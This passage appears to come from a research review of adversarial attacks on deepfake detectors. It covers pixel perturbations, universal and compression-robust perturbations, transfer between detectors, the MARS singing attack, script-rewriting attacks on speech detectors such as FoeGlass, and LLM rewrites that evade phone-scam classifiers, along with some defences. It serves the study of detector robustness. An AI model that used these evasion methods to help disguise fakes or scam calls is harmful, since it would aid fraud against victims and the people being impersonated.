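| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step changes to any number of pixels | Full | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| One visible patch, covering 1% of every image | Full | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| One altered setting in the face generator | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| One-step changes built on a surrogate | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The attack on the face generator finds one setting for fine details, such as freckles, that makes the generator's faces tend to pass as real without edits to the finished pictures.

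The researchers trained a smaller network themselves as the surrogate. Its AUROC was 0.85, lower than the target's, but attacks built on it still transferred to the target.

Making real photographs look fake was harder. Getting half of the photographs misclassified required changing almost 7% of their pixels. This kind of attack could help someone discredit genuine evidence.

The detector was unusually fragile, as a network of the same design trained to classify everyday objects withstood perturbations more than 16 times as large. The average perturbation that fooled the detector had a regular pattern aligned with the 8 × 8 blocks that JPEG compression uses. Carlini and Farid suspected that the detector had learned to rely on a compression artefact in its training images, but had not confirmed this.

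They also point out that many attackers don't need a perturbation. Someone who wants a believable profile picture can use any realistic face. If a detector catches 90% of fake portraits, that person needs to upload only about ten, on average, to get one through.

### Surviving compression

Websites usually compress and resize uploaded videos, which can destroy a finely tuned perturbation. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, measured this effect on two detectors that score each video frame separately. With full access to the detectors, they made 99.9% of the fake frames pass as real to XceptionNet and 98.2% to MesoNet. After JPEG compression of each frame, the rates fell to 58.5% and 92.7%. These rates include the few frames the detectors would have missed anyway.

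Their remedy was to average over transformations. At each step, the program makes several altered copies of the current frame by blurring, shifting or resizing it, or by adding noise. It then follows the gradient of the average loss,

(1/n) × the sum over i of loss(tᵢ(x′)),

where x′ is the attacked frame and t₁ to tₙ are the random alterations. A change that works only on the exact original pixels contributes little to this average, so the program favours changes that still work on the altered copies.

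Take an invented detector and two neighbouring pixels. Raising the first pixel by one step lowers the "fake" score by 4 points, and lowering the second by one step lowers it by another point. Suppose that shrinking and re-enlarging the picture replaces both pixels with their average:

| Change | Fall in score, picture untouched | Fall in score, picture resized | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
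| First pixel up, second down | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both pixels up | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The plain gradient attack produces the change in the first row, which resizing cancels completely. Averaging produces the change in the second row, which is weaker on a picture that hasn't been resized but survives resizing.

With averaging, XceptionNet classified 98.2% of the compressed frames as real. But the perturbations were also about three times as large, which accounts for part of the improvement. When Hussain and colleagues compared the two methods at the same perturbation size, averaging raised the success rate from 74.7% to 85.0%. After heavy compression in the common H.264 video format, the averaged attack still succeeded on 80% of frames against XceptionNet and 91% against MesoNet.

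The team also attacked both detectors without using their internals. They submitted slightly different frames and estimated the gradient from the changes in the score. This took about 985 queries per frame, or 2,153 with averaging, so a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second would need roughly 300,000 to 650,000. An online service could easily notice or block that many queries.

### One perturbation for many frames

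Attacking each frame of a video separately takes expertise and computing time. In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) looked for a single perturbation that an attacker could add to every frame of any video.

They attacked winning entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public contest. These detectors find the face in each frame, crop and resize it, score it, and combine the scores. Two detectors may crop the same face differently, so a perturbation built for one may be misaligned for the other. The researchers averaged over shifts, changes of size and noise to make the attack less sensitive to these differences, which helps it transfer between detectors as well as survive processing.

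To make a single perturbation δ for all frames, they minimised

the sum over x of the average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), real) + c‖δ‖₂,

where x runs over a large collection of fake frames, t over the transformations, and L is the detector f's loss for the label "real". The last term keeps the perturbation faint. Because the same δ has to work on many faces, it can't depend on the details of any one of them. Once somebody has computed it, other people can add it to new videos without understanding how it works. A perturbation that many people share would also give defenders a fixed pattern to look for.

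### Transfer among sixty detectors

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) notes that the shared perturbation also fooled detectors not used to build it. But the earlier perturbation study covered only four detectors, which differed in several ways at once, so it could not show why attacks transfer.

Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of earlier training (on everyday objects or on face recognition) and five sets of fake images. They then took 2,000 fake images made with 36 techniques and attacked each one on all 60 detectors, changing no colour value by more than 8/255 of its full range. They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and a second attack that averages over transformations.

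Both attacks fooled the detector they were built on almost every time. When the team tried the altered images on the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average, and the averaging attack 19.52%. This suggests that an attacker who doesn't know the target detector has little chance of fooling it.

However, the average success rate applies to an attacker who picks one surrogate at random and tries once. If ten surrogates each produce attacks that fool the target on a different tenth of the images, the average is 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten can fool the target on every image.

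The team therefore also counted an image as a success if either attack, using any eligible surrogate, produced a version that fooled the target. They excluded surrogates that shared the target's network design or had trained on all of its fake images. The success rate was 64.48%, or 96.37% without these exclusions.

The 64.48% figure is an upper bound, because an attacker can't know which version of an image will work without testing them on the target. Under the study's rules, each target had 30 or 40 eligible surrogates, which gives 60 or 80 versions of each image. An attacker who could submit them all and see the verdicts could reach this rate with far fewer queries than Hussain and colleagues needed for a single frame, but an attacker with only one attempt could not.

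The choice of surrogate strongly affects an attack's success, even with a single attempt. AutoAttack succeeded 22 percentage points more often when the surrogate and the target had the same network design, other things being equal. For the averaging attack, the success rate rose by 21 points when the two shared the same kind of earlier training and by 19 when they shared the same set of fake images. These results may explain why Carlini and Farid's attack transferred so well from one surrogate, since it belonged to the same family of networks as its target and was trained on images from the same generator. A company that builds its detector on a public network therefore gives attackers a useful starting point, even if it keeps the finished detector secret.

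Before any attack, the 60 detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.93 on the kind of fake they had trained on, 0.75 on a mixture of kinds, and 0.63 when the images also came from another collection. Detectors this weak may catch many fakes by only a narrow margin, so stronger detectors could be harder to fool.

### Adversarial training on a second dataset

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (January 2026), Serrano, Umlil and Thomas tested whether the protection that image detectors gain from adversarial training carries over to a new collection of videos. They trained five types of detector on frames from FaceForensics++ and tested them on that dataset and on Celeb-DF-V2. They attacked the detectors with the one-step gradient attack, projected gradient descent, and an attack designed to disturb an image's frequency patterns as well as its pixels.

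These are the shares of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the three attacks:

| Attacked examples in training | Same dataset, attack built on the same type of detector | Same dataset, another type | New dataset, same type | New dataset, another type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
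| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, built on all five types | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| Frequency attack, built on all five types | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

Training on all three attacks almost eliminated errors on the familiar dataset but slightly increased them on the new one. Only training on the frequency attack reduced errors on the new dataset, and the improvement was small. The detectors' accuracy on unattacked images doesn't explain this, because adversarial training barely changed AUROC on the familiar dataset and raised it from 0.80 to about 0.82 on the new one. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned to recognise the particular traces the attacks left in the training images.

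The percentages for the new dataset include images that a detector would have misclassified without any attack, and an AUROC of 0.80 implies a good number of those.

The 1.1% figure also doesn't show how well the retrained detector would withstand attacks built against it. Serrano and colleagues describe this test as white-box, but they built every attack on detectors that had not had adversarial training. An attacker who could download the retrained detector would attack it directly. GREATER's attacker, which adapted to a retrained text detector, still succeeded almost half the time.

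Protection was weaker against an attack missing from the training data. Detectors trained on two of the attacks and tested on the third misclassified 30% to 40% of attacked images from the familiar dataset and 56% to 73% from the new one.

### Singing voices

A digital recording of speech typically contains thousands of values per second, and an attack on the waveform changes them slightly. The words stay the same, unlike in attacks that alter the script. Listeners are less likely to notice changes at moments and frequencies where the recording is loud, because the louder sound masks them.

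*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this masking effect in MARS, an attack on detectors of synthetic singing. Developers build the best of these detectors by taking a large network that has learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings and training it further on real and synthetic songs. Liao and colleagues found that the network could not tell real from synthetic singing before this further training, so its vectors at that stage mainly describe how the voice sounds. After the training, the vectors also reflect traces of synthesis.

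MARS uses both versions of the network. For a synthetic song x and its altered version x′, it minimises

L = −a(x′)·a(x) + γ d(x′)·d(x),

where a gives a song's vector in the original network, d gives its vector in the attacker's own detector, and γ sets the balance. Every vector has length 1, so each product is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The first term keeps the song's general sound close to the original. The second moves the song away from the features that led the detector to call it synthetic. Before each of these steps, MARS takes a trial step that changes the song's general sound, and computes the gradient from there.

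The team tested MARS on 24 detectors, each combining one of eight pre-trained networks with one of three kinds of classifier. Without access to any of them, the attack succeeded 89.36% of the time on average, compared with 76.28% for the best older method. Its success rate exceeded 90% against 18 of the 24 detectors and was lowest, at 54.79%, against one built on a large version of the HuBERT network.

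Half of the 24 "unseen" targets resembled the attacker's surrogates. Six used the same pre-trained networks, and another six used closely related ones. The other 12 still averaged 88.3%, so this overlap doesn't explain the high average. A more important limitation is that the surrogates and the targets were all trained on different parts of the same collection of songs. MARS also did well on a separate Chinese collection, but the detectors in all these tests were built from public research models, and none was a commercial product.

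It is less clear why MARS works. Liao and colleagues give much of the credit to the trial step, but in one test, removing it lowered average success only from 86.7% to 85.7%. In the main comparison, a version that apparently also lacked the trial step averaged 66%. The researchers do not explain the difference.

Twenty volunteers with musical backgrounds listened to 300 altered songs. They reported no suspicious noise in 85% of cases when they heard the altered song alone, and noticed no difference in 75% of cases when they could compare it with the original. A platform that receives only the altered version can't make this comparison.

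MARS also withstood five countermeasures, including MP3 compression, filtering and adversarial training. Compression sometimes helped the attack, possibly because it removed traces of synthesis that the detector relied on.

### A defence for speech detectors

Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, tested a defence against another kind of attack, in which a generative network processes the whole fake recording and outputs a new version. The attacker trains the network to fool a group of detectors without changing the sound too much. With three such networks, the average accuracy of seven detectors fell from 95.5% to 59.8% on one dataset and from 99.4% to 38.5% on another. One network reduced the accuracy of the detector RawNet3 from 99.9% to 0.3%, while another network hardly affected it.

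SHIELD is based on the assumption that these networks leave traces in the sound. It passes each recording through its own generative network and compares the input with the output. This adds traces to a genuine recording, so the two versions should differ noticeably, whereas an attacked recording already has similar traces, so its two versions should be more alike. Another network learns to tell the two cases apart.

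SHIELD averaged more than 98% accuracy on each of three datasets. It did about as well when the attacker and the defender used different generative networks, which suggests that it had not simply learned to recognise one network's output.

However, Uddin and colleagues tested SHIELD only on real recordings and attacked fakes, not on unattacked fakes, which a working detector would also have to catch. They also did not train an attack to fool SHIELD itself, or try small perturbations like those that MARS adds. The results therefore show that SHIELD can recognise the output of three generative networks, but not that it would stop an attacker who knew about it.

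### Whole videos

There is much less evidence about complete videos than about single images or recordings. Mamede and colleagues tested still images, and Serrano and colleagues tested separate video frames. Hussain and colleagues attacked one detector that ignores the soundtrack but examines seven frames together, so it could in principle detect a perturbation that flickers from frame to frame. With full access, they fooled it every time on uncompressed video. The averaging attack also succeeded every time after compression, but it needed a perturbation more than four times as large as against XceptionNet. When they could only query the detector, success after compression fell to 51% with averaging and 24% without.

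None of these studies attacked a deepfake detector that combines sound and picture. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on models that process sound or video. Most of the adversarial attacks in its summary table target speech recognition, and none targets a deepfake detector. Defences are often limited to one medium too. Adversarial training for audio detectors has used sound alone, according to *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning* (2024).

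A detector that combines audio and video might be harder to fool because it could check whether the lips match the speech, and perturbing only one track might leave a mismatch. But an attacker with access to the detector could compute gradients for both tracks and alter them together. The results for separate images and recordings don't show which effect would matter more.

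## Fooling speech detectors by changing the script, 2025 to 2026

An attacker would normally try to fool a speech deepfake detector by altering the recording, since the detector receives only sound. But an attacker can also edit the script from which the speech is synthesized, because changing the words changes the sound. Word substitutions that researchers developed for text classifiers can therefore also work against speech detectors.

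Let T be the script, G the speech synthesiser and F the detector, which gives the probability that a recording is real. The attacker looks for a new script T′ such that

F(G(T′)) > τ and sim(T, T′) ≥ t,

where τ is the probability above which the detector accepts speech as real. The second condition is the same limit on changes in meaning as for written text. The voice and the synthesiser stay the same, and nobody edits the finished sound file.

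### Nine voices and three public detectors

Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, tested this attack on 1,439 English scripts averaging 11 words. In a first trial, they replaced one random word in each script with a synonym. The detector AASIST-2 then accepted up to 5.7% of the recordings as real. In a sentence about an actor, changing "successful" to "good" raised the detector's probability of real speech from 3.6% to 80.5%.

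They then searched for damaging words with TextFooler's greedy method and the related methods PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack. Each deletion or replacement requires a new recording for the detector to score. This takes little time, because the fastest synthesiser in the study produced about 12 recordings a second.

The team used nine synthetic voices, four of them clones of celebrities, and three public detectors, which they first adjusted to recognise each voice better. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the four search methods:

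| Voice | AASIST-2 | CLAD | RawNet-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British man | 58.1% | 54.7% | 1.1% |
| British woman | 67.1% | 36.2% | 38.4% |
| American man | 58.0% | 56.6% | 0.0% |
| American woman | 64.6% | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Donald Trump | 69.9% | 37.3% | 11.4% |
| Elon Musk | 22.5% | 36.9% | 0.1% |
| Taylor Swift | 82.0% | 79.0% | 11.5% |
| Oprah Winfrey | 20.1% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Man, newer synthesiser | 62.2% | 91.6% | 21.5% |

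The same attack could fail completely or succeed more than 90% of the time, depending on the voice and the detector. CLAD's 56.6% for the American man is probably too high. It averages four runs, and in one of them the detector's accuracy before the attack was 34.0%, compared with 99.8% in the other three. Without that run, the average is 42%.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that female voices are easier to pass off as real. For the British and American voices, this holds in five of the six comparisons between a man and a woman with the same accent. But CLAD was easier to fool with the British man than with the British woman, and Winfrey's voice was among the hardest to pass off as real. There was only one man and one woman for each accent, so the differences may come from the individual voices.

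The altered scripts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.88 to 0.95. Morris and colleagues had to set a minimum similarity of 0.98 before people generally agreed that an altered sentence kept its meaning, so many of these scripts would probably fail that test. Nguyen and colleagues did not ask listeners whether the altered speech sounded odd.

### Two commercial detectors

The team also tested two commercial detectors, which they call API-A and API-B, using TextFooler and 100 scripts per synthesiser. They chose the voice that each detector had recognised best, to make the attack as hard as possible. These are the shares of synthetic recordings that the detectors caught:

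| Synthesiser | API-A, before | API-A, after | API-B, before | API-B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coqui | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| F5 | 99% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Kokoro | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 95% | 32% | 100% | 96% |

The paper's abstract gives API-A's largest drop in accuracy as from 100% to 32%, but the results table lists a starting accuracy of 95%, which is consistent with the attack success rate of 66.3%.

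API-B's results barely changed under attack, but much of this apparent strength comes from its tendency to label speech as fake. On a separate collection of real and synthetic speech, it wrongly flagged 71.9% of the real recordings, compared with 37% for API-A. A detector that flagged every recording would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Comparing the two detectors at the same false positive rate would be fairer.

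Nguyen and colleagues also simulated a scam in which a fraudster with a cloned voice impersonates Brad Pitt and asks for €830,000. API-A gave each of the five original lines they tested a less than 1% probability of being real, and gave the altered lines between 58% and 90%. But a victim might well notice the alterations, which included replacing kidney cancer with liver cancer, and "immediately" with "succinctly" in a request for help.

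### Why the words matter

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the training data. Most public detectors learn from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection in which the fake recordings have slightly longer and more complex scripts than the real ones. A detector could rely on this difference instead of traces of synthesis.

Their results do not fit this explanation well. In the attacks, scripts that became more complex were more likely to pass as real, but they should have been easier to catch if the detector had learned that complex language is a sign of fake speech. It is also unclear how much the fake and real scripts in the training data differ in perplexity. In one table, the average for the fake scripts is 27 points higher than for the real ones. In another, which separates male and female voices, it is about 4 points higher for men and 2 points lower for women.

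Features of the sound predicted the attacks' results better than the complexity of the language did. One of the strongest predictors was how tightly the detector's vectors for a voice cluster together. Nguyen and colleagues measure this as

AES = (1/N) × the sum over i of cos(eᵢ, c),

where e₁ to e_N are the vectors of N recordings of the voice and c is their average. If this value is close to 1, the detector represents every recording of the voice in almost the same way, whatever the words, and the attack rarely works. If it is lower, changing the words moves the vector further and may take it across the boundary. This would explain why success depends on the combination of voice and detector.

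A newer collection, ASVspoof 5, provides better evidence of a link between language and detection. In *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) sorted the collection's training recordings into 32 groups by spoken content. Most groups contained only fake speech, so a detector could often get the right answer from the words alone.

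They then trained a detector to ignore the content. A second branch of the network tries to recover what the speaker is saying, and training reverses the gradient from that branch before it reaches the shared part of the network. In effect, the shared part minimises

L = L₁ − λL₂,

where L₁ is the error in separating real from fake speech, L₂ is the second branch's error in recovering the content, and λ sets the balance. The network therefore learns features that help to detect fakes but make the content hard to recover. A further component limits how much information this process removes, because some of it may also help detection.

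On nine other collections combined, the equal error rate fell from 13.67% to 8.72%. The limiting component alone lowered it to 11.83%, so only part of the gain came from ignoring the content. On ASVspoof 5's own test set, the new detector did worse than the best contest entry, with an error rate of 5.26% compared with 3.30%. One would expect this if the contest entries had learned to use content clues that help only within that collection. Dao and colleagues did not test whether their detector resists attacks on the script.

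### FoeGlass

Nguyen and colleagues start with a fixed message and change a few words. In *FoeGlass*, Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues (2026) let a language model write any script and choose settings such as voice and speed where the synthesiser offers them. They aim to find a detector's blind spots so that its developers can fix them.

FoeGlass repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes a script, along with its reasoning.
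2. The synthesiser turns the script into a recording.
3. The detector gives the probability that the recording is real, and a second program measures how much it differs from earlier ones.
4. The results go back to the language model, together with the most successful attempts so far and the most recent failures.

The measure of difference stops the model from submitting the same successful script repeatedly. For a new recording x, it is

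d(x) = 1 − the largest value of cos(w(x), w(z)) over all earlier recordings z,

where w gives a vector that describes the sound. Dehdashtian and colleagues use the closest earlier recording because an average would hide repetition. An exact copy of one recording could still be far from most of the others, but its distance from the closest one would be zero. If d is too small, FoeGlass asks for a different script.

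The team tested eight detectors with three synthesisers and compared FoeGlass with the same language model working without feedback. Across the 24 combinations, an average of 38% of recordings passed as real without feedback, 65% with FoeGlass, and 72% when the model also started with three examples of earlier attempts.

The results for individual combinations varied as widely as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. The share that passed rose from 2.24% to 96.29% in the most successful case and stayed at about 4% in another. Four of the detectors already missed more than 95% of the speech from one synthesiser, Kokoro, so FoeGlass could hardly raise the share there.

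FoeGlass also fooled detectors that had been trained on speech from the same synthesiser. Four of the eight had been trained on ASVspoof 5, which includes speech from the synthesiser VITS, and each missed less than 1% of the VITS recordings in that collection. When the language model wrote new scripts for VITS without feedback, one of these detectors missed 64% of the recordings. FoeGlass raised this to 93%. Much of that detector's weakness therefore existed before the search, and the training collection had covered only a small part of what VITS can produce.

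These figures differ from the usual attack success rates because the scripts don't have to preserve a given meaning. Many of the successful scripts were casual remarks about social plans. A scammer who needs to ask for money has less freedom and would probably succeed less often.

Dehdashtian and colleagues tested the recordings made to fool each detector on the other seven. They report that in almost every case, more of these recordings passed as real than recordings made without feedback, but they show the results only as coloured grids and give no overall rate. The eight detectors share two basic network designs and two training collections. Mamede and colleagues found that similarities of this kind help attacks transfer between image detectors.

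To test FoeGlass as a defence, the team used it to attack the detector RawNetLite with VITS speech, then retrained two detectors on the results. These are the shares of ordinary VITS recordings that each detector missed:

| Training | RawNetLite | AASIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 49.6% | 15.2% |
| Retrained on speech made without feedback | 29.6% | 5.2% |
| Retrained on FoeGlass speech | 8.2% | 0.2% |

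The paper labels these figures accuracy but describes the falls as improvements, so they must be miss rates. AASIST benefited even though FoeGlass had attacked only RawNetLite. But the test recordings came from scripts written without feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new FoeGlass attack would still succeed. The team also didn't report how often the retrained detectors wrongly flagged real speech.

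An attacker can also change the synthesiser instead of the script. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes retraining the vocoder, the part of a synthesiser that produces the final waveform, using a loss that includes the outputs of one or more detectors. This requires a synthesiser that the attacker can retrain.

### Recognising speakers by their words

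Rewriting a script can also protect a real speaker from being identified. A voice changer hides how someone sounds but leaves their words unchanged, and authorship models can compare transcripts of speech much as they compare written texts.

*Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (2023) introduced a benchmark for this, based on phone calls in which strangers discussed an assigned topic. The easiest of its three levels doesn't control for topic. In the middle level, two transcripts by the same speaker are always on different topics, while two by different speakers are on the same topic. In the hardest level, the different speakers are the two people on the same call.

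In *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, Aggazzotti and Smith (2025) built a verifier that counts features such as common words, letter sequences and fillers like "um". Its AUROC was about 0.86 on the easiest difficulty level, 0.83 on the middle one and as high as 0.89 on the hardest. They take the last result as a sign that style remains useful when the topic is strictly controlled.

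Another possible explanation is that the verifier learned from its training pairs, which had the same design, that two transcripts with closely matching content usually come from the two sides of one conversation, and therefore from different people. A model that mainly compares meaning did even better on this level, at 0.94, and the stylometric verifier's most useful features there included the words "friends", "family" and "computer". The middle level is probably a better guide to how much speaking style reveals about who is speaking.

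Mistakes by automatic transcription software give speakers little protection from being identified by authorship models. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared human transcripts with the output of five programs that got 14% to 32% of the words wrong. The authorship model LUAR had an AUROC of 0.71 on the human transcripts and between 0.67 and 0.74 on the automatic ones. Some errors may help identify the speaker, because a program that writes down an unusual pronunciation as it sounds preserves a clue to who is talking.

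The models still did better than chance when the researchers replaced every word with "lucubratory". This left only the number of words in each turn, and people tended to speak in turns of similar length from one call to the next. Part of this effect comes from how the transcripts divide the conversation, so turn length may be less useful elsewhere.

In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) tried to hide these habits by transcribing the calls, paraphrasing the transcripts with a language model, and synthesising the result in another voice. When they changed only the voice, a verifier based on the words could still link the speakers, and it became more accurate with more of each conversation. After paraphrasing, it did about as well as chance. Paraphrasing several turns together hid the speaker better than paraphrasing one at a time.

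The paraphrases lost some of the content. On a scale where identical transcripts score 1, GPT-5 did best with 0.74, and the other models scored between 0.58 and 0.70, except those too small to follow the instructions, which scored about 0.5. GPT-5 also cut the average turn from 9.4 words or word pieces to 5.6. The verifier had not been trained on paraphrased speech, and Zhai and colleagues' results with written text suggest that such training would help.

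The disguised calls were also easy to recognise as synthetic. A speech detector was highly accurate after a few turns, whereas Binoculars, applied to the transcript, needed much more material. Converting the paraphrases to speech and back to text made them harder for Binoculars to detect, perhaps because the extra steps removed some of the language model's style.

### Classifiers for phone scams

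Some security tools transcribe phone calls and classify the words as a scam or an ordinary conversation. Unlike deepfake detectors, these tools apply equally to human and synthetic callers.

In *Talking Like a Phisher*, Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) trained ten simple classifiers on transcripts of Korean calls, half of them scams. They then had language models rephrase the scam scripts and add harmless conversation. The classifiers weight each word by how often it appears in a call and how rare it is in other calls, so new wording and padding both weaken the signs of a scam.

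After GPT-4o rewrote all 609 scam scripts, the classifiers' average accuracy fell from 97.66% to 81.35%. The worst classifier caught 64.5% of the rewritten scams and the best caught 95.9%. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the first covers scams and ordinary calls in a test set, while the second covers only scams. The 609 scripts also include those the classifiers had trained on, which may have made the rewrites easier to catch. If so, the attack would do more damage with new scripts.

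In a smaller test, rewrites by another model, Qwen2.5, lowered accuracy about twice as much as GPT-4o's, but they often went off topic. GPT-4o's rewrites had a BERTScore of 0.72 to 0.75, which Li and colleagues regard as good preservation of meaning. Their printed example gives reason to doubt this, because the original describes an investigation into bank accounts involved in a fraud, while the rewrite is a rambling chat about how people use their accounts and what happened to a friend. That rewrite might evade the classifier but fail to persuade anyone to hand over money.

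Li and colleagues never turned the scripts into speech. A scammer with a cloned voice might face both kinds of detector at once, and would need a script whose words seem harmless and whose recording sounds real. None of these studies tested scripts against both kinds of detector together.

### How the attacks compare across media

A small change to a script can greatly change the resulting audio. Replacing one word alters thousands of values in the recording and may shift everything after it, which would exceed any of the limits that researchers set on waveform attacks. Training a detector to resist faint perturbations therefore gives no particular reason to expect protection against a new script. Filtering cannot restore an original recording either, because the synthesiser produces the attacked recording directly from the new words.

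An attacker with full access to the detector and the synthesiser could, in principle, compute gradients through both back to the words, but would face the same obstacle as in gradient attacks on written text. Nguyen and colleagues and the FoeGlass team used queries instead.

*SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026) directly compares attacks on script and sound. It tests five audio language models, which can listen to a recording and explain their verdict in words. When the models gave their reasoning, changes to the script succeeded 61.73% of the time on average, compared with 47.38% for changes to the sound, such as background noise and altered pitch. Without reasoning, the averages were about 72% for script changes and 34% for sound changes.

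The comparison favours the script attack because it searches for the most damaging words, whereas the changes to the sound were standard distortions, not gradient attacks. With reasoning, the results of script changes also varied between models, from 31.5% to 90.0%. Sound changes led models to contradict their verdicts in their explanations more often than script changes did. But a separate classifier using those explanations recognised script attacks more reliably (F1 of 87%) than sound attacks (77%). Its overall F1 fell from 78% to 54% on models that had learned to reason from a different set of examples.

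A script change that fools a detector may not fool it over the phone, even though the changed words survive compression. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), detectors often rely on traces of synthesis at frequencies above 8 kHz, which phone compression removes. Without its best evidence, a detector may also miss the fake when there is no attack.

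The table compares script attacks with the other kinds. For video, most of the evidence comes from still images and separate frames.

| | Text | Speech, through the script | Speech and singing, through the waveform | Images and video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **What the attacker changes** | Characters, words or whole sentences | Words, and sometimes voice settings, before synthesis | Values in the finished recording | Pixel values, usually frame by frame |
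| **What counts as small** | Few changed words, or a high similarity score | The same as for text, with no limit on the change in sound; FoeGlass sets no limit at all | A faint perturbation, or one that louder sound masks | A limit on the change to each pixel, or on the number of pixels |
| **Use of gradients** | Indirect: to rank replacements or train a rewriting model | None in these studies, which use queries | Direct | Direct |
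| **Whether a defender can reverse it** | Often for look-alike and invisible characters; not for rewording | No | Sometimes, though MARS withstood compression and filtering | Compression removes some perturbations, but attackers can prepare for it |
| **Transfer to other detectors** | Often good between public detectors, usually poor from public to commercial ones | Usually better than no attack for FoeGlass, with no overall rate | 89% on average for MARS, with detectors trained on one collection of songs | 7% to 20% on average from one surrogate; up to 64% if the attacker can try many versions |
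| **Loss of meaning** | Common with rewording; none with character tricks | Common, as with text | None: the words stay the same | None: the scene stays the same |
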